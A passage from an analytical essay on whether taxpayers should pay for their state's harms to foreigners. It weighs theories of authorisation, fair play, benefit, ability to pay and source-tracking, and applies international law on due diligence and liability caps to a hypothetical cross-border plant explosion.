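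Pasternak would have the victims pursue the leaders and others who are to blame. Suppose that a dictatorship owes 300 billion and foreign courts can seize 30 billion from its rulers and their associates. That leaves 270 billion unpaid, and Ukrainians in this position might reasonably ask why their own taxpayers should pay to rebuild the country instead. Collins objects that if governments can find ways to take money from the guilty in a dictatorship, they should be able to do the same in a democracy, where Pasternak says that charging people according to their blame is almost never practical.

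*Intentional Citizenship and Historical Wrongs*, a chapter of Pasternak's book, argues that willing participants can owe a share even for wrongs their state did before they were born. This would cover young taxpayers in the host state if it borrowed to pay the bill. But Collins reports that the regime must have been democratic both when it did the wrong and when it pays. So if Russia became a democracy in 2040, its citizens still wouldn't owe Ukrainians compensation on this ground. Charging West Germans for Nazi crimes would likewise need a different justification.

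### Fair play and the state's debts

The legal scholar Jeff King thinks it is a mistake to make a state's debts depend on its citizens' attitudes. In *Responsible citizens of responsible states* (2024), he argues that part of a state's function is to remain legally responsible over long periods, whoever governs it and however people feel about it. According to І. Н., King asks whether exempting citizens of undemocratic states from paying reparations because they don't take part willingly would also mean that nobody should lend to those states, since their governments would have no right to make their citizens repay the loans.

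A defender of Pasternak could argue that citizens may owe something on a loan that paid for a hospital they use, even if a dictator took it out, but have less reason to repay a loan that he spent on tanks. Still, lenders choose to deal with a dictatorship and can charge more interest for the risk, while the people it invades have no choice. If citizens must repay the lenders, it is hard to see why they should owe the victims of the invasion nothing.

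King bases citizens' liability on fair play, the idea that people who rely on a cooperative arrangement should do their share to maintain it because others are doing theirs. Everyone in a territory needs a state that lasts and can make binding commitments. A state that dropped its debts whenever its citizens stopped identifying with it could hardly sign a treaty or promise a pension. Meeting its debts is therefore part of maintaining a state, and those who rely on it should contribute. Like Stilz, King treats liability as part of the wider question of why citizens have obligations to their state.

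Fair play more easily accounts for several people who pose problems for Pasternak's theory. The mafia boss relies on the state while doing nothing to support it, so he clearly isn't doing his share. The employee who never thinks about politics and the foreign nurse also rely on the state. A Spaniard who opposed the war would owe her share too, without anyone having to claim that she took part in the war. King suspects that Pasternak's talk of participation is still faintly linked to blame, although Pasternak means to separate the two.

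Dawn's objection to Miller applies here too, since a citizen might want to keep a reliable state without paying for its wrongs. King's theory gives a partial answer, because a reliable state pays what it owes. But states sometimes refuse to compensate foreigners and still find lenders. So a state can function without paying every debt, and fair play by itself may not show that taxpayers must pay this particular debt.

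Oppressed citizens are also a problem for this argument. King thinks an adapted form of fair play can apply even under unjust regimes. The Belarusian protester uses her state's roads and hospitals, but it would be strange to tell her that she owes fair play to a state that has jailed her friends. She might owe something to her neighbours, who keep the hospitals running, without owing anything towards a war that neither she nor they could stop.

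King's article appeared in a journal symposium on the book, to which Pasternak contributed a short *Response to critics* (2024). Her theory is compatible with part of what he says, because she allows for other grounds of liability in the book and relies on intentional citizenship only when those don't apply. King accepts that willing participation can strengthen and extend citizens' existing duties. On that view, the taxpayer who identifies with her state may owe more than fair play requires, but her neighbour who feels nothing for it would still have to pay something.

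## Benefit, ability to pay and how to divide the bill

A taxpayer may have gained from the plant without ever wanting it, and she may be able to afford 80 whatever she thinks of her state. Some philosophers hold that such facts can make her liable even if she didn't authorise or take part in anything. Benefit and ability to pay also matter for dividing the bill, since some people gain more than others and some can afford to pay more.

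### The wrong hedge

In *‘A Doctrine Quite New and Altogether Untenable’*, the political theorist Daniel Butt imagines a man and a woman who are neighbours with unruly hedges. While the man is on holiday, the woman leaves £1,000 and a note asking a gardener to cut her hedge into the shape of a peacock. An enemy of hers swaps the note for one that sends the gardener to the man's hedge. The man is delighted when he comes home, because he had wanted exactly this peacock and had written to the same gardener but forgotten to post the letter. When his neighbour knocks, he opens the door with an envelope of cash in his hand. She explains what happened and asks for the envelope.

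Butt thinks the man should hand it over, although audiences disagree sharply about the case. Under the *beneficiary-pays principle*, someone who benefits from another person's wrongdoing can owe something to its victims, even if he neither caused nor sought the benefit. Butt argues that it is inconsistent to condemn a wrong but refuse to help undo it when helping would leave you no worse off than if the wrong had never happened. He compares this to telling a child that a bully was wrong to throw her ball over your fence, but that she can't have it back.

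The title of Butt's article comes from the philosopher David Hume, who refused to pay a contractor for house repairs he had not ordered. Butt agrees that the law should not enforce such bills, because tradesmen could then force their services on anyone. But Hume's contractor chose to do the work, unlike the neighbour, who didn't choose to pay for someone else's peacock.

Butt limits the principle so that beneficiaries pay only if the wrongdoer can't, and pay no more than is needed to cover the victim's loss. He also doubts that a state should enforce the duty against individuals, since an outsider can't easily tell how much someone values a particular benefit, such as a peacock. He is less worried about large groups, because few people would deny that a nation benefits from greater prosperity or longer lives.

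### What the taxpayers gained

The tax that the plant paid over 20 years happened to equal the residual bill, but that doesn't by itself mean taxpayers should give the money back.

But most of that revenue came from running a lawful plant, not from wrongdoing. Suppose the state wrongly skipped inspections that would have cost 15 million a year and halved the risk of an accident. Over 20 years it saved 300 million, or 6 per taxpayer. On Butt's principle, she would owe roughly that amount, because the explosion itself benefited nobody.

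Butt suggests that a wider principle might also cover gains from innocent mistakes and bad luck, though he thinks it would need a different defence and would give weaker reasons for paying. It would also need limits, since few people think a roofer who gets more work after a storm owes the homeowners anything.

Barry and Kirby (2017), in *Skepticism about Beneficiary Pays*, offer an example closer to the plant. Two villages fish the same river, and neither can know that the fish could run out. The upstream village stores its surplus in the snow, and one year the downstream village goes hungry. Nobody is to blame, but it seems clear that the upstream villagers should share their stores. Unlike the roofer, they gained from the same activity that caused the loss. A defender of the charge could say the same of the host state, and would not need to claim, as Miller does, that its citizens had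 a fair say. However, the upstream village still has its surplus fish, whereas the state has probably spent its revenue.

It is also unclear what to compare the gain with. Duus-Otterström (2017) explains in *Benefiting from Injustice and the Common-Source Problem* that the usual test is whether someone is better off than she would otherwise have been, but some philosophers ask only whether the event produced a good that she now has. Barry and Kirby think the second test can be enough. They mention white-owned businesses in South Africa that profited under apartheid but claimed they would have done better without it. Such businesses still seem to owe something to apartheid's victims.

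The two tests give very different figures. A worker who earned 40,000 a year at the plant, and would have earned 38,000 elsewhere, gained 2,000 on the first test and 40,000 on the second. Asking for her whole salary would be absurd, so the first test is a better guide to how much someone owes, though the second may help to identify who owes something.

Even then, a tax office would struggle to trace the gains. *The moral force of the benefit principle* gives the example of a highway that benefits people who never use it, because it takes traffic off the country road outside their house. Such indirect benefits are sometimes larger than the direct ones. Cheap electricity from the plant might have kept a bakery open at the other end of the country without the baker or her customers knowing it.

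Critics also ask why a beneficiary should pay these particular victims rather than others. In Duus-Otterström's example, Ada steals $100 from Bob, gives it to Clare, who knows nothing about the theft, and disappears. Someone else steals $100 from David. If Clare should give up the money, why should Bob get it rather than David? Robert Huseby, in *Should the beneficiaries pay?* (2015), rejects the beneficiary-pays principle altogether, and critics like him think Clare could just as well toss a coin to choose between them. Duus-Otterström replies that if Ada wanted to hurt Bob by enriching someone he disliked, Clare has a special reason to repay Bob, because doing so defeats Ada's plan.

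Nobody planned for the plant to explode, so this reply doesn't help the villagers much. The taxpayer's gain may show that she has money she can't complain about losing, but not that the villagers have the first claim to it. Fornaroli, in *On corrective and distributive requirements*, argues that the principle is defensible only as distributive justice, which concerns how much people should have, and not as a way to right wrongs. If that is correct, benefiting from the plant is not so different from being able to pay.

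### Those who can afford it

Caney (2010), in *Climate Change and the Duties of the Advantaged*, uses ability to pay to supplement the principle that polluters should pay for climate change. His argument, as Huseby reports it, starts from cases where those responsible can't or won't pay. If the people who can afford the cost don't pay it either, it must fall on people who can't afford it or stay with the victims. This is a good reply to a rich taxpayer who says that she had no part in the explosion, because the poor taxpayer and the villagers had no part in it either.

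Huseby builds his proposal for compensating the victims of states on this argument. Under it, the citizens of the responsible state should pay if they can afford to and are not the least able of those who could pay, provided that charging them encourages them to control their state. If they are the least able, one has to weigh the unfairness of charging them against the incentive lost by letting them off. If they can't pay at all, the duty passes to others who can, perhaps in another country.

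Huseby accepts that this makes citizens pay for what is, from their point of view, bad luck. But the victims have had bad luck too, and usually much worse. He thinks it makes sense for the burden to fall on those who can best bear it.

The victims' wealth also matters. Huseby says that the poor need not compensate the rich for a loss if the rich are still better off than the poor afterwards and the poor are not morally responsible for it. If the explosion ruined holiday villas belonging to foreign millionaires, poor taxpayers in the host state would owe them nothing on his view, and the millionaires might have to bear the loss themselves.

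Huseby's conclusion seems acceptable as a rule about taxpayers, because they didn't cause the damage, unlike a poor driver who dents a millionaire's car and still has to pay for the repair. It is less acceptable as a rule about the state. If inspectors negligently let the villas burn, it would be odd for the state to owe nothing because its citizens are poor. The state could owe the money and collect it from its richer citizens.

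Pasternak gives ability to pay a smaller role, relying on it only when the residents are rich and the wrong is egregious, according to Collins in *Avia Pasternak, Responsible Citizens, Irresponsible States*. Collins sees no reason not to apply it to a rich country's lesser wrongs too, and adds that a charge based on ability should rise steeply with income instead of being equal.

A harder problem is that ability to pay doesn't explain why the villagers should bill the host state's taxpayers instead of a banker in a third country, who may be able to spare 80 more easily than most of those taxpayers. Huseby relies on incentives to explain this.

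### Does the bill make governments more careful?

Huseby argues that citizens who expect to pay for their state's wrongs have a reason to prevent them, and that this is enough to justify charging them rather than other people who could pay. He treats this incentive as a reasonable assumption and cites no data to support it. His case for charging citizens depends largely on it, because he would look for other people to charge wherever the incentive is weak.

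The missing inspections, for example, would have cost 15 million a year and cut the yearly chance of an accident from 1 per cent to half a per cent. If taxpayers must cover the residual bill, the inspections save them 0.005 × 4 billion, or 20 million a year on average, but if the villagers bear the loss, they save taxpayers nothing. A finance ministry that cared only about its budget would therefore pay for the inspections only if taxpayers had to cover the bill.

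The effect on voters would be tiny. The inspections would cost each taxpayer 0.30 a year and save her 0.40, and nobody changes her vote for a gain of 0.10. If liability makes states more careful, it probably does so through officials who manage budgets and insurers who want to see safety reports. That would work as long as the state has to pay, largely regardless of which citizens the money comes from. The incentive is therefore a good reason to bill the host state, but not to charge any particular taxpayer.

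Sharing the cost widely could even make some people less careful. Collins asks why Tim, the teenager who dropped the bookcase, would watch his feet if he knew his friends would help pay for any accident. Similarly, a company that expects the treasury to cover whatever its insurers don't may buy less insurance. The incentive argument therefore supports taking as much as possible from the company and the officials before turning to taxpayers.

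Charging people for an accident that has already happened can't prevent it, so the benefit must come from how the charge affects later decisions. Someone could test this by comparing inspection budgets before and after a state accepted liability for an industry. Comparing accidents would be harder because serious ones are rare.

### A duty to change the rules

Other philosophers give taxpayers a different kind of duty. Young (2006) argues in *Responsibility and Global Justice* that obligations of justice can arise from the social processes that connect people, even across borders. On this *social connection model*, people share responsibility for an unjust arrangement because their actions help sustain it, not because they belong to a group that did wrong.

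Young contrasts the social connection model with ordinary liability in five ways. The model doesn't single out perpetrators, and it examines the background conditions in which people act as well as unusual acts that break the rules. It looks forward more than back, the responsibility is shared, and people can meet it only by acting together. Liability suits cases like burglary, where the burglar should return the television he stole, but if the lamps on a street have been broken for years, all the residents might have to do something about them under the social connection model.

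Taxpayers in the host state might thus have a duty to press for better inspections, or for a law that makes dangerous companies carry more insurance. Customers abroad who buy the plant's products might share that duty. The duty doesn't depend on whether any of them voted for the plant or feel attached to a state, so the theory needs neither intentional citizenship nor an account of who belongs to the state. Marin's *Structural responsibility* ties the responsibility to people's power to transform the structures they live within. On that view, a newspaper owner or a union leader would probably have more responsibility than a pensioner.

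A duty to improve the rules would do more for people living near the next plant than for the villagers whose wells are already poisoned, and it doesn't settle how much money anyone owes those villagers. Citizens could have both this duty and a duty to pay compensation, but people who think taxpayers owe no compensation might still accept a duty to vote for safer licensing.

The model also risks excusing voters too easily. *Iris Young, Radical Responsibility, and War* credits it with turning Americans' attention to dismantling the military system that contributes to unjust wars, but objects that it plays down their culpability, as a political collective, for re-electing George W. Bush and so continuing the war in Iraq. Voters in the host state who knowingly re-elected a negligent government would seem just as evasive if they talked only about future reforms.

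### Source-tracking

Collins thinks a state's duty, like a person's, often rests on several of these grounds at once, so she doesn't choose between them. If a mountaineer is badly injured, the strongest climber should help him down. If the injury is slight, the duty might fall to his closest friend, and if someone caused the injury, it might fall to that person. When the person who caused it is also his sister and an excellent climber, her reasons to help add up.

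On her *source-tracking* rule, members share the cost of a group's duty according to how far the grounds of that duty apply to each of them. The calculation has four steps:

1. Give each ground of the state's duty a weight, so that the weights add up to 100 per cent.
2. Divide the cost between the grounds in those proportions.
3. Divide each part among the members to whom that ground applies, in proportion to how far it applies.
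4. If a ground applies to nobody, drop it and rescale the others so that they again add up to 100 per cent.

Suppose the host state's duty to the villagers rests 50 per cent on its wrongdoing, 30 per cent on its ability to pay and 20 per cent on its benefit from the plant. People who did wrong would then pay 2 billion of the 4 billion. Another 1.2 billion would be divided according to people's ability to pay, and the remaining 800 million according to how much they benefited. Collins uses similar weights in an example about Australian reparations to Aboriginal people.

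If no individual did wrong, there is nobody to pay the first 2 billion. Collins then drops wrongdoing as a ground for payment and raises the weight of ability to pay from 30 to 60 percent and of benefit from 20 to 40 percent. Of the 4 billion total, 2.4 billion is divided according to ability to pay and 1.6 billion according to benefit.

Collins allows the rescaling in the last step only if the remaining grounds could justify the whole payment on their own. If ability and benefit together could justify only 2.5 billion, the villagers would get 2.5 billion. There is also a limit to how much each ground can justify. If the only benefit that counts is the 300 million saved on inspections, benefit can justify only that amount, not 1.6 billion, and ability would have to justify the other 3.7 billion, if it could.

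Collins says that anyone who finds the smaller payment unacceptable should ask whether ability to pay or benefit deserves more weight than they first gave it. This is sensible, but it lets people adjust the weights until they get the answer they wanted. Collins admits that precise numbers will rarely be plausible and that people with different views will have to compromise. The method is still useful because it makes people say what each part of the charge is for.

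Cases in which nobody did wrong may also be rare. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank off Belgium, killing 193 people, because a crew member was asleep when he should have been closing the bow door. The inquiry blamed sloppiness throughout the company. Collins points out that a company becomes sloppy because people accept bad excuses, ignore warnings and fail to challenge each other. If the officials and others who did such things at the licensing agency could fairly pay 400 million between them, the remaining 3.6 billion would split into 2.16 billion allocated by ability to pay and 1.44 billion by benefit.

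The state might instead have done nothing wrong. Suppose it was right to keep the plant running through a freezing winter because hospitals needed the power. Eggert (2024), in *Compensating beneficiaries*, argues that people can have a claim to compensation even when the act that harmed them was justified. Her main example is a military rescue that injures bystanders. She adds that those who caused the harm are not necessarily the ones who should pay. In the plant's case, no share of the bill would be for wrongdoing, and it would seem natural to ask the people who had electricity that winter to pay.

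Source-tracking also faces the problem of the rich banker abroad. Collins considers the Rohingya, a minority persecuted in Myanmar. Australia might have more capacity to help them, but only Myanmar can repair its relationship with them. Likewise, a richer country could rebuild the villages, but only the host state and its people can regain the villagers' trust. This gives the host state's taxpayers a connection to the villagers that doesn't depend on incentives. The connection is a better explanation of why they should pay at all than of why they should pay 4 billion, because a full apology and a smaller sum might also restore trust.

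### Comparing the shares

To compare the ways of dividing the bill, suppose that 10 million of the taxpayers earn 20,000 a year, 30 million earn 40,000 and 10 million earn 120,000. A tenth of each group lives near the plant. Half the benefit went to those 5 million people through jobs and cheaper power, and the other half went equally to everyone through public services. The progressive charge is a flat rate on income above 20,000.

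| Rule | Low earner, far from plant | Low earner, near plant | Middle earner, far from plant | High earner, far from plant | Total raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 4 billion |
| Progressive | 0 | 0 | 50 | 250 | 4 billion |
| By benefit | 40 | 440 | 40 | 40 | 4 billion |
| By blame | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 million |
| Source-tracking, 60 per cent ability and 40 per cent benefit | 16 | 176 | 46 | 166 | 4 billion |

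The blame rule raises only the 10 million that the minister and the inspectors could fairly pay, so it is the best rule for taxpayers but leaves the villagers with almost nothing.

Equal shares are simple, but a share of 80 is 0.4 per cent of a low earner's income and less than 0.07 per cent of a high earner's. Pasternak (2010), in *Sharing the costs of political injustices*, defended equal shares, arguing that citizens of some democracies have a valuable bond, formed by pursuing worthy goals together, which obliges them to share the costs equally when things go wrong. She compares them to people pushing a car out of the mud, who all deserve the same thanks. Collins replies that if they push too far and run over the owner's cat, the person whose job was to check the way should come forward and take most of the anger. Solidarity might just as well lead richer members to pay more.

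Under the benefit rule, a low earner near the plant would owe 440, more than 2 per cent of her income, although she lived with the danger every day. Under source-tracking she would still owe 176, slightly more than a high earner elsewhere would owe. Collins suggests that progressive taxation is often a good substitute for tracing benefits when a wrong enriched the whole economy. It would poorly match benefits concentrated in one region, but it would spare the low earner, and a government could recover some of the local gains through a levy on the landowners and firms that profited most.

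Source-tracking is fairly favourable to people who campaigned against the plant, because they owe nothing for the state's wrongdoing. Collins imagines Americans who protested against the invasion of Iraq asking why they should help pay for Iraqis' recovery. They have a good complaint if their state's duty rests only on its wrongdoing, but if it rests on ability to pay, they should help because they can afford to.

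It is less clear whether campaigners should pay for benefits they didn't want. Unterreiner suggests in *The Paradox of the Benefiting Samaritan* that the duty to give up such benefits may vary with a person's intentions in acquiring and using them. A campaigner who bought electricity from the only grid available would then owe less than one who moved to the region for the cheap power. On the table's figures, if 5 million campaigners far from the plant were excused the 16 they each owe for benefit, the other 45 million would each pay less than 2 more. Checking who had really campaigned might well cost more than that.

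### Taxes, cuts and debt

A government can choose fair shares and still divide the bill unfairly through the way it raises the money. Collins observes that Pasternak tends to describe states as spreading these costs roughly equally, but that in practice the burden almost always falls unequally, even if nobody intended it.

Taxes give a government the most control over who pays. Collins suggests matching each tax to one of the grounds for the state's duty. If a state's duty to cut emissions rests equally on causation, ability to pay and benefit, it might raise a third of the money from petrol users, a third from the wealthy and a third from oil or transport companies. The host state could similarly combine a levy on dangerous industries with a higher rate of income tax. Both taxes would charge some people who shouldn't pay and miss some who should, but they would make fewer of these mistakes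 than an equal charge would.

Spending cuts can be much harsher. If the host state took the 4 billion from clinics that 20 million people use, each of them would lose the equivalent of 200, and many would be low earners. Collins thinks a burden that falls hardest on the poorest needs a special justification. None of the grounds for charging citizens seems to provide one, since the poorest are no more to blame than anyone else and are less able to pay.

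Borrowing makes the yearly cost look small. At 3 per cent interest over 30 years, the host state would repay about 204 million a year, which is roughly 4 per taxpayer each year and about 122 over the whole period. Collins adds that public borrowing can raise interest rates for citizens who need loans, so a young couple with a mortgage might pay more than this.

If incomes grew by 1.5 per cent a year, taxpayers in the thirtieth year would earn about 56 per cent more than today's, and their greater ability to pay is some reason to leave them part of the bill. Whether they benefit is a further reason only if they still use things that the plant's revenue paid for. But a government that can pass the cost to people who don't yet vote has less reason to be careful.

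The villagers can't wait for a long argument about tax rates, so some borrowing is probably justified. The host state could borrow the 4 billion, pay the villagers at once, and repay the loan over five years through a progressive tax. Taxpayers would pay an average of about 17 a year, or 87 in all. Low earners would pay nothing, and most of the money would come from people who were already taxpayers when the plant exploded.

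## When the danger comes from a private company

Every rule for dividing the 4 billion assumes that the host state owes it. This is easy to accept after an invasion, because soldiers act for their state, but the people who ran the plant worked for a company that ran it for profit. Something else must therefore connect the state to the accident, and that connection must give the state a responsibility that can pass to taxpayers under an argument like Stilz's, Pasternak's or Butt's.

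### Whose conduct it was

In international law, *attribution* means treating someone's conduct as a state's own. The conduct of a state's organs, such as ministries and courts, is attributed to it, as is the conduct of others who act under their direction, instigation or control. A company's conduct is not attributed to the host state merely because the company is based there. As the International Law Commission notes in its 2001 rules on state responsibility, a state could in theory answer for everyone linked to it by nationality, residence or incorporation. International law avoids this, partly to limit responsibility to what the state does as an organisation and partly to respect the autonomy of people who act on their own account.

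In the Commission's older example, from 1923, assassins on Greek territory killed the chairman and several members of an international commission that was marking the border with Albania. Jurists advising the League of Nations concluded that a state is responsible for such a crime only if it neglected to take all reasonable measures to prevent it and to bring the criminal to justice. Similarly, when a crowd seizes a foreign embassy, the government is not responsible for the seizure itself, only for any failure to protect the embassy or to regain control of it.

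This rule also has some moral appeal, because a state that had to pay for whatever its residents did to foreigners would have a strong reason to watch all of them closely. But under the rule, a claim against the host state must be about something the state itself did or failed to do, which may account for only part of the damage.

### What due diligence requires

The host state's most likely failure is a lack of due diligence, the care a state must take to prevent serious harm to others from activities under its jurisdiction. The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001) cover activities that international law permits but whose physical consequences risk causing significant harm across a border. They presumably would not cover a bank whose collapse ruined foreign savers, but they do cover the plant.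 Because the plant stands on the host state's territory, the host state must take the precautions.

Neighbouring states can ask to help manage the risk, but they can't veto the project. The Commission adds that a state's failure to take precautions does not imply that the activity itself is unlawful. The plant could therefore have been lawful when it exploded, even though the state had broken the law by failing to supervise it.

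In July 2025 the International Court of Justice explained what due diligence requires of states, in reply to a UN General Assembly request about climate change. Under the United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice on the obligations* (2025), a state must have laws, administrative procedures and means of enforcement, and must be vigilant enough to make them work. Its rules must cover private operators as well as public ones. A state must take more care when the possible harm is more likely or more serious, and rich states must do more than poor ones. A state may not ignore plausible signs of danger just because the science is uncertain.

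Some participants had argued that private companies' greenhouse gas emissions are not attributable to states. The Court answered that attribution is not at issue, because a state is responsible for its own failure to regulate the companies. Granting licences to explore for fossil fuels, or subsidising them, may be part of such a failure. A state is responsible only if it failed to take measures within its power, not simply because harm occurred.

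Even a careless state owes compensation only for damage that its carelessness caused. The Court requires "a sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the two. It will not presume this link, but a state can't avoid paying merely because the damage also had other causes.

The skipped inspections would have halved the chance of an accident, so after an explosion there is roughly an even chance that they would have prevented it. A strict judge might award the villagers nothing from the state, and a generous one the whole 4 billion. Charging the state half, or 40 per taxpayer, would match the odds, but it would be the wrong amount if an inquiry later found the cause, because inspections would have prevented an accident caused by a crack that any inspector would have noticed but made no difference to one caused by a meteorite.

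### A plant that is merely there

Suppose a company illegally stores explosives in a warehouse near the border, and officials have no reason to suspect it. If the warehouse blows up, the state has done nothing that its citizens could have authorised or taken part in. Their taxes maintained the roads that the company's lorries used, but that doesn't make them participants, just as it doesn't make them participants in burglaries when burglars use the roads. The argument from benefit doesn't require the state to have acted, so it might still apply to a taxpayer. But if the warehouse brought in 2 million in tax, her share of the benefit is 0.04.

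Location does give the host state a special role. The villagers can't send inspectors across the border, so they depend on the only government that can. This is a good reason for the host state to regulate dangerous companies, but it isn't a reason to charge a state that has regulated them properly.

### Neglect and licences

If parliament debated how often to inspect the plant and chose badly, it was still settling a dispute about acceptable danger, which Stilz thinks citizens need a state to do, whereas a ministry that never got round to writing any rules did not settle that dispute. Stilz could answer that citizens also need the state to keep watch, and that a state that fails to do so is still acting for them, just as a nightwatchman who falls asleep is still working for his employer. That answer seems fair if the ministry failed to write rules because it was disorganized or overworked.

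Neglect is harder for Pasternak to account for. The crews over Dresden each did their part in a raid, but it is odd to say that someone did their part in an oversight. She would probably say that citizens take part in governing the country, including its industry, and that they govern it badly if nobody inspects the plant. This connects taxpayers to the explosion only loosely. The benefit from neglect is easier to identify, but the 300 million saved on inspections covers less than a tenth of the bill.

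A state shouldn't be liable for an accident merely because it licensed the plant, even though having an official consider and approve the plant seems to involve the state more deeply. States license millions of drivers and don't normally pay when one of them hits a cyclist. The duty of prevention also requires states to authorise dangerous activities in advance, and a government that let companies build plants without permission would be more careless than one that issued licences. Making the state liable for licensing would penalise it for taking a precaution that the law demands.

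The terms of the licence matter more than its existence. Unlike a driving licence, which certifies that someone can drive, the plant's licence approved a particular danger to particular villages. If officials knew that an accident could cost 10 billion and that the company and its insurers could raise only 6 billion, they knowingly left the villagers exposed to a loss of 4 billion. If the decision was public, authorisation and participation both apply to it more easily than to neglect, because citizens could have read about it and objected. Parliament could have refused the licence, demanded more insurance or promised to cover the gap. Since it did none of these, the state can't fairly treat the gap as the villagers' bad luck.

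### Subsidies and caps

In the 1980s the United States supported the contras, rebels who were fighting the government of Nicaragua. The International Court of Justice held that heavy subsidies, and even general control over a dependent force, did not make the United States responsible for everything the rebels did. According to the International Law Commission, the United States was responsible for its own support, and for the rebels' acts only in particular instances where it had taken part and given directions. Owning a company also does not make a state responsible for the company's acts, unless the company exercises public powers or the state uses its ownership to bring about a particular result.

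A subsidy may matter more morally than it does in the law of attribution. Steinhoff objects that the taxpayer did nothing comparable to hitting a car, but if the state helped to pay for the plant, her money helped to build it. Suppose the plant cost 2 billion and the state contributed 500 million, or 10 per taxpayer. Taxpayers might then owe a quarter of the 10 billion in damage, or perhaps more if the company would never have built the plant without the subsidy. But if the 500 million paid for a second containment wall, it made the villagers safer and is no reason to charge anyone.

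The taxpayer didn't choose to give the money, so even with the subsidy, an argument from authorisation or participation is still needed. She has already lost 10 and may have received no benefit in return, unless the plant lowered her electricity bill.

A legal cap on the company's liability is a stronger reason to charge the state. The International Law Commission's *Draft principles on the allocation of loss* (2006) includes the usual arguments that caps encourage companies to continue dangerous but useful work, help keep insurance affordable, and give companies something in return for having to pay without proof of fault. The Commission also warns that a low cap can become a licence to pollute and leave victims with unmet claims. Some regimes therefore provide a second source of money. Under the 1992 rules on oil tankers, the shipowner's liability was originally capped at 59.7 million special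 drawing rights, an international unit of account, and a fund covered further damage up to a total of 135 million.

Suppose the company and its insurers could have paid 8 billion after the explosion, but parliament had capped their liability at 6 billion. Half of the residual bill, 2 billion, then exists only because the host state took away part of the villagers' claim. If the chance of an accident is 1 per cent a year, the cap is worth about 20 million a year to the company. If nobody else covers the gap, the villagers in effect subsidise the company by that amount.

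The state should at least replace the 2 billion, or 40 per taxpayer. Stilz's argument can make citizens responsible for this debt if parliament adopted the cap openly and meant the treasury to guarantee compensation beyond it. Without such a guarantee, the cap passes a cost to strangers, and the state can't do this on its citizens' behalf because they have no right to do it themselves. Her theory might then excuse the taxpayers because the law was so unfair to the villagers. Pasternak's theory handles this better, since it counts a published law as part of the project citizens take part in, whether or not the law respects foreigners' rights. Citizens who bought cheaper electricity because of the cap also benefited from it.

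### Orders from the ministry

Under the International Law Commission's rules, a company's conduct counts as the state's own if the state instructed, directed or controlled that particular conduct. Suppose the managers want to shut the plant for repairs during a cold winter, and the energy ministry orders them to keep it running. If the unrepaired fault then destroys the plant, the taxpayer is in much the same position as after a war. The arguments from authorisation and participation apply as they do to any other act of the state, with the same weaknesses.

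The order wouldn't make the state responsible for everything that happened that winter. If the plant exploded because a technician lit a cigarette beside a gas tank, the order would explain only why the plant was running. The Commission says a state that gives lawful instructions doesn't generally take on the risk that someone will carry them out unlawfully.

### When the state was careful

Suppose instead that the host state exercised due diligence, but an earthquake stronger than any on record destroyed the plant. The state has then committed no wrong. The Court did not consider whether states owe anything in such cases, because the General Assembly had asked only about the consequences of breaking the law.

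The International Law Commission dealt with them in its 2006 principles, which assume that the state has met all its duties of prevention. It recommends that each state arrange compensation in four stages:

1. The operator, usually the company running the activity, is liable without proof of fault.
2. The operator must have insurance or other financial security to cover claims.
3. In suitable cases, the whole industry pays into a national fund.
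4. If all this is not enough, the state should ensure that more money is available.

Even the last stage doesn't oblige the treasury to pay, since the state can look for the money elsewhere. The principles are also not binding, because the UN General Assembly resolution that contains them, *Principles on the allocation of loss in the case of transboundary harm* (2006), only takes note of them and commends them to governments. The "adequate" compensation they recommend may be less than full, as long as it is not arbitrary or grossly disproportionate to the damage. A host state could argue that 6 billion out of 10 billion was adequate and that it did not owe the rest.

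The moral case for a debt without fault is stronger than the legal one. A parliament that calls the plant a reasonable risk presumably means that its expected gains exceed its expected losses, including losses abroad. If the gains go to the host state and the losses to the villagers, the larger gains do not help the villagers, but they do mean that the people who gained could compensate them and still be better off. The Commission likewise thinks the case for liability without fault is stronger when one side has introduced the risk unilaterally.

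It would be weaker if the danger ran both ways. If the villagers' own country had a similar plant just across the border, each population would accept a risk in return for being allowed to impose one on the other. The two governments might reasonably agree to each bear their own losses. Even then, an agreement to share the losses would probably be better for both, because only one side is likely to have an accident.

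There is also the practical objection that a state may not have saved enough by the time an accident happens. The tax of 200 million a year easily covers the expected residual bill of 40 million a year (1 per cent of 4 billion). But a state that saved 40 million a year would have only 800 million after 20 years. States could pool the risk. If the hosts of 100 such plants each paid 40 million a year into a common fund, it would collect 4 billion a year, enough for the one accident they could expect in an average year. A host state that could have joined such a fund but chose not to has little reason to complain about the size of its bill.

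Not every argument for making citizens pay their state's debts works when the state was careful. Butt's main principle doesn't apply because nobody did wrong, but taxpayers who gained from the plant resemble the upstream villagers who should share their fish. Pasternak's theory is mainly about repairing wrongs, although her comparison with a bet could also cover bad luck. Stilz's argument fits best because it covers sensible decisions that turn out badly.

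Someone who rejects all these arguments might still accept a narrower one about equal treatment. The International Law Commission says that states should apply their compensation arrangements without discrimination based on nationality or residence. Suppose the explosion also poisoned wells on the host state's side of the border and the treasury compensated the owners in full. The state would then need a good reason to refuse the same help to the villagers a mile away. But if the state leaves its own people uncompensated, the villagers have no claim under this argument.

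### Why the owners should pay first

The International Law Commission's main explanation for making the company pay before the state is the belief that whoever creates a high risk for profit should bear the consequences. The company also controls the plant and understands processes that it may keep secret from others. If it has to pay for accidents, it will probably include their cost in its prices, so that the people who buy its electricity also pay for the risk. Otherwise, taxpayers who never bought any would be subsidizing the price.

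Making the company pay can still leave its owners with the profits they have already received. Suppose it paid shareholders 150 million a year for 20 years, or 3 billion, before the accident bankrupted it. The shareholders lose the value of their shares but normally keep the 3 billion, while taxpayers who received much less from the plant are asked to pay 4 billion. The ordinary rule that shareholders risk only what they invested therefore works like another legal cap.

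Recovering old dividends would be difficult and sometimes unfair. A pension fund that bought its shares a month before the explosion received none of those dividends, and its members are no more to blame than the taxpayers. But the fund chose the investment and could spread its risks, while the taxpayers never chose to insure the plant. It would be better to act before an accident by making the company buy more insurance or keep a reserve before it pays dividends. The Commission's definition of an operator can also include a parent company that actually controls the plant, which makes it harder for a rich group to put its most dangerous business into a poor subsidiary. The definition excludes employees, so the careless technician wouldn't face a bill for billions.

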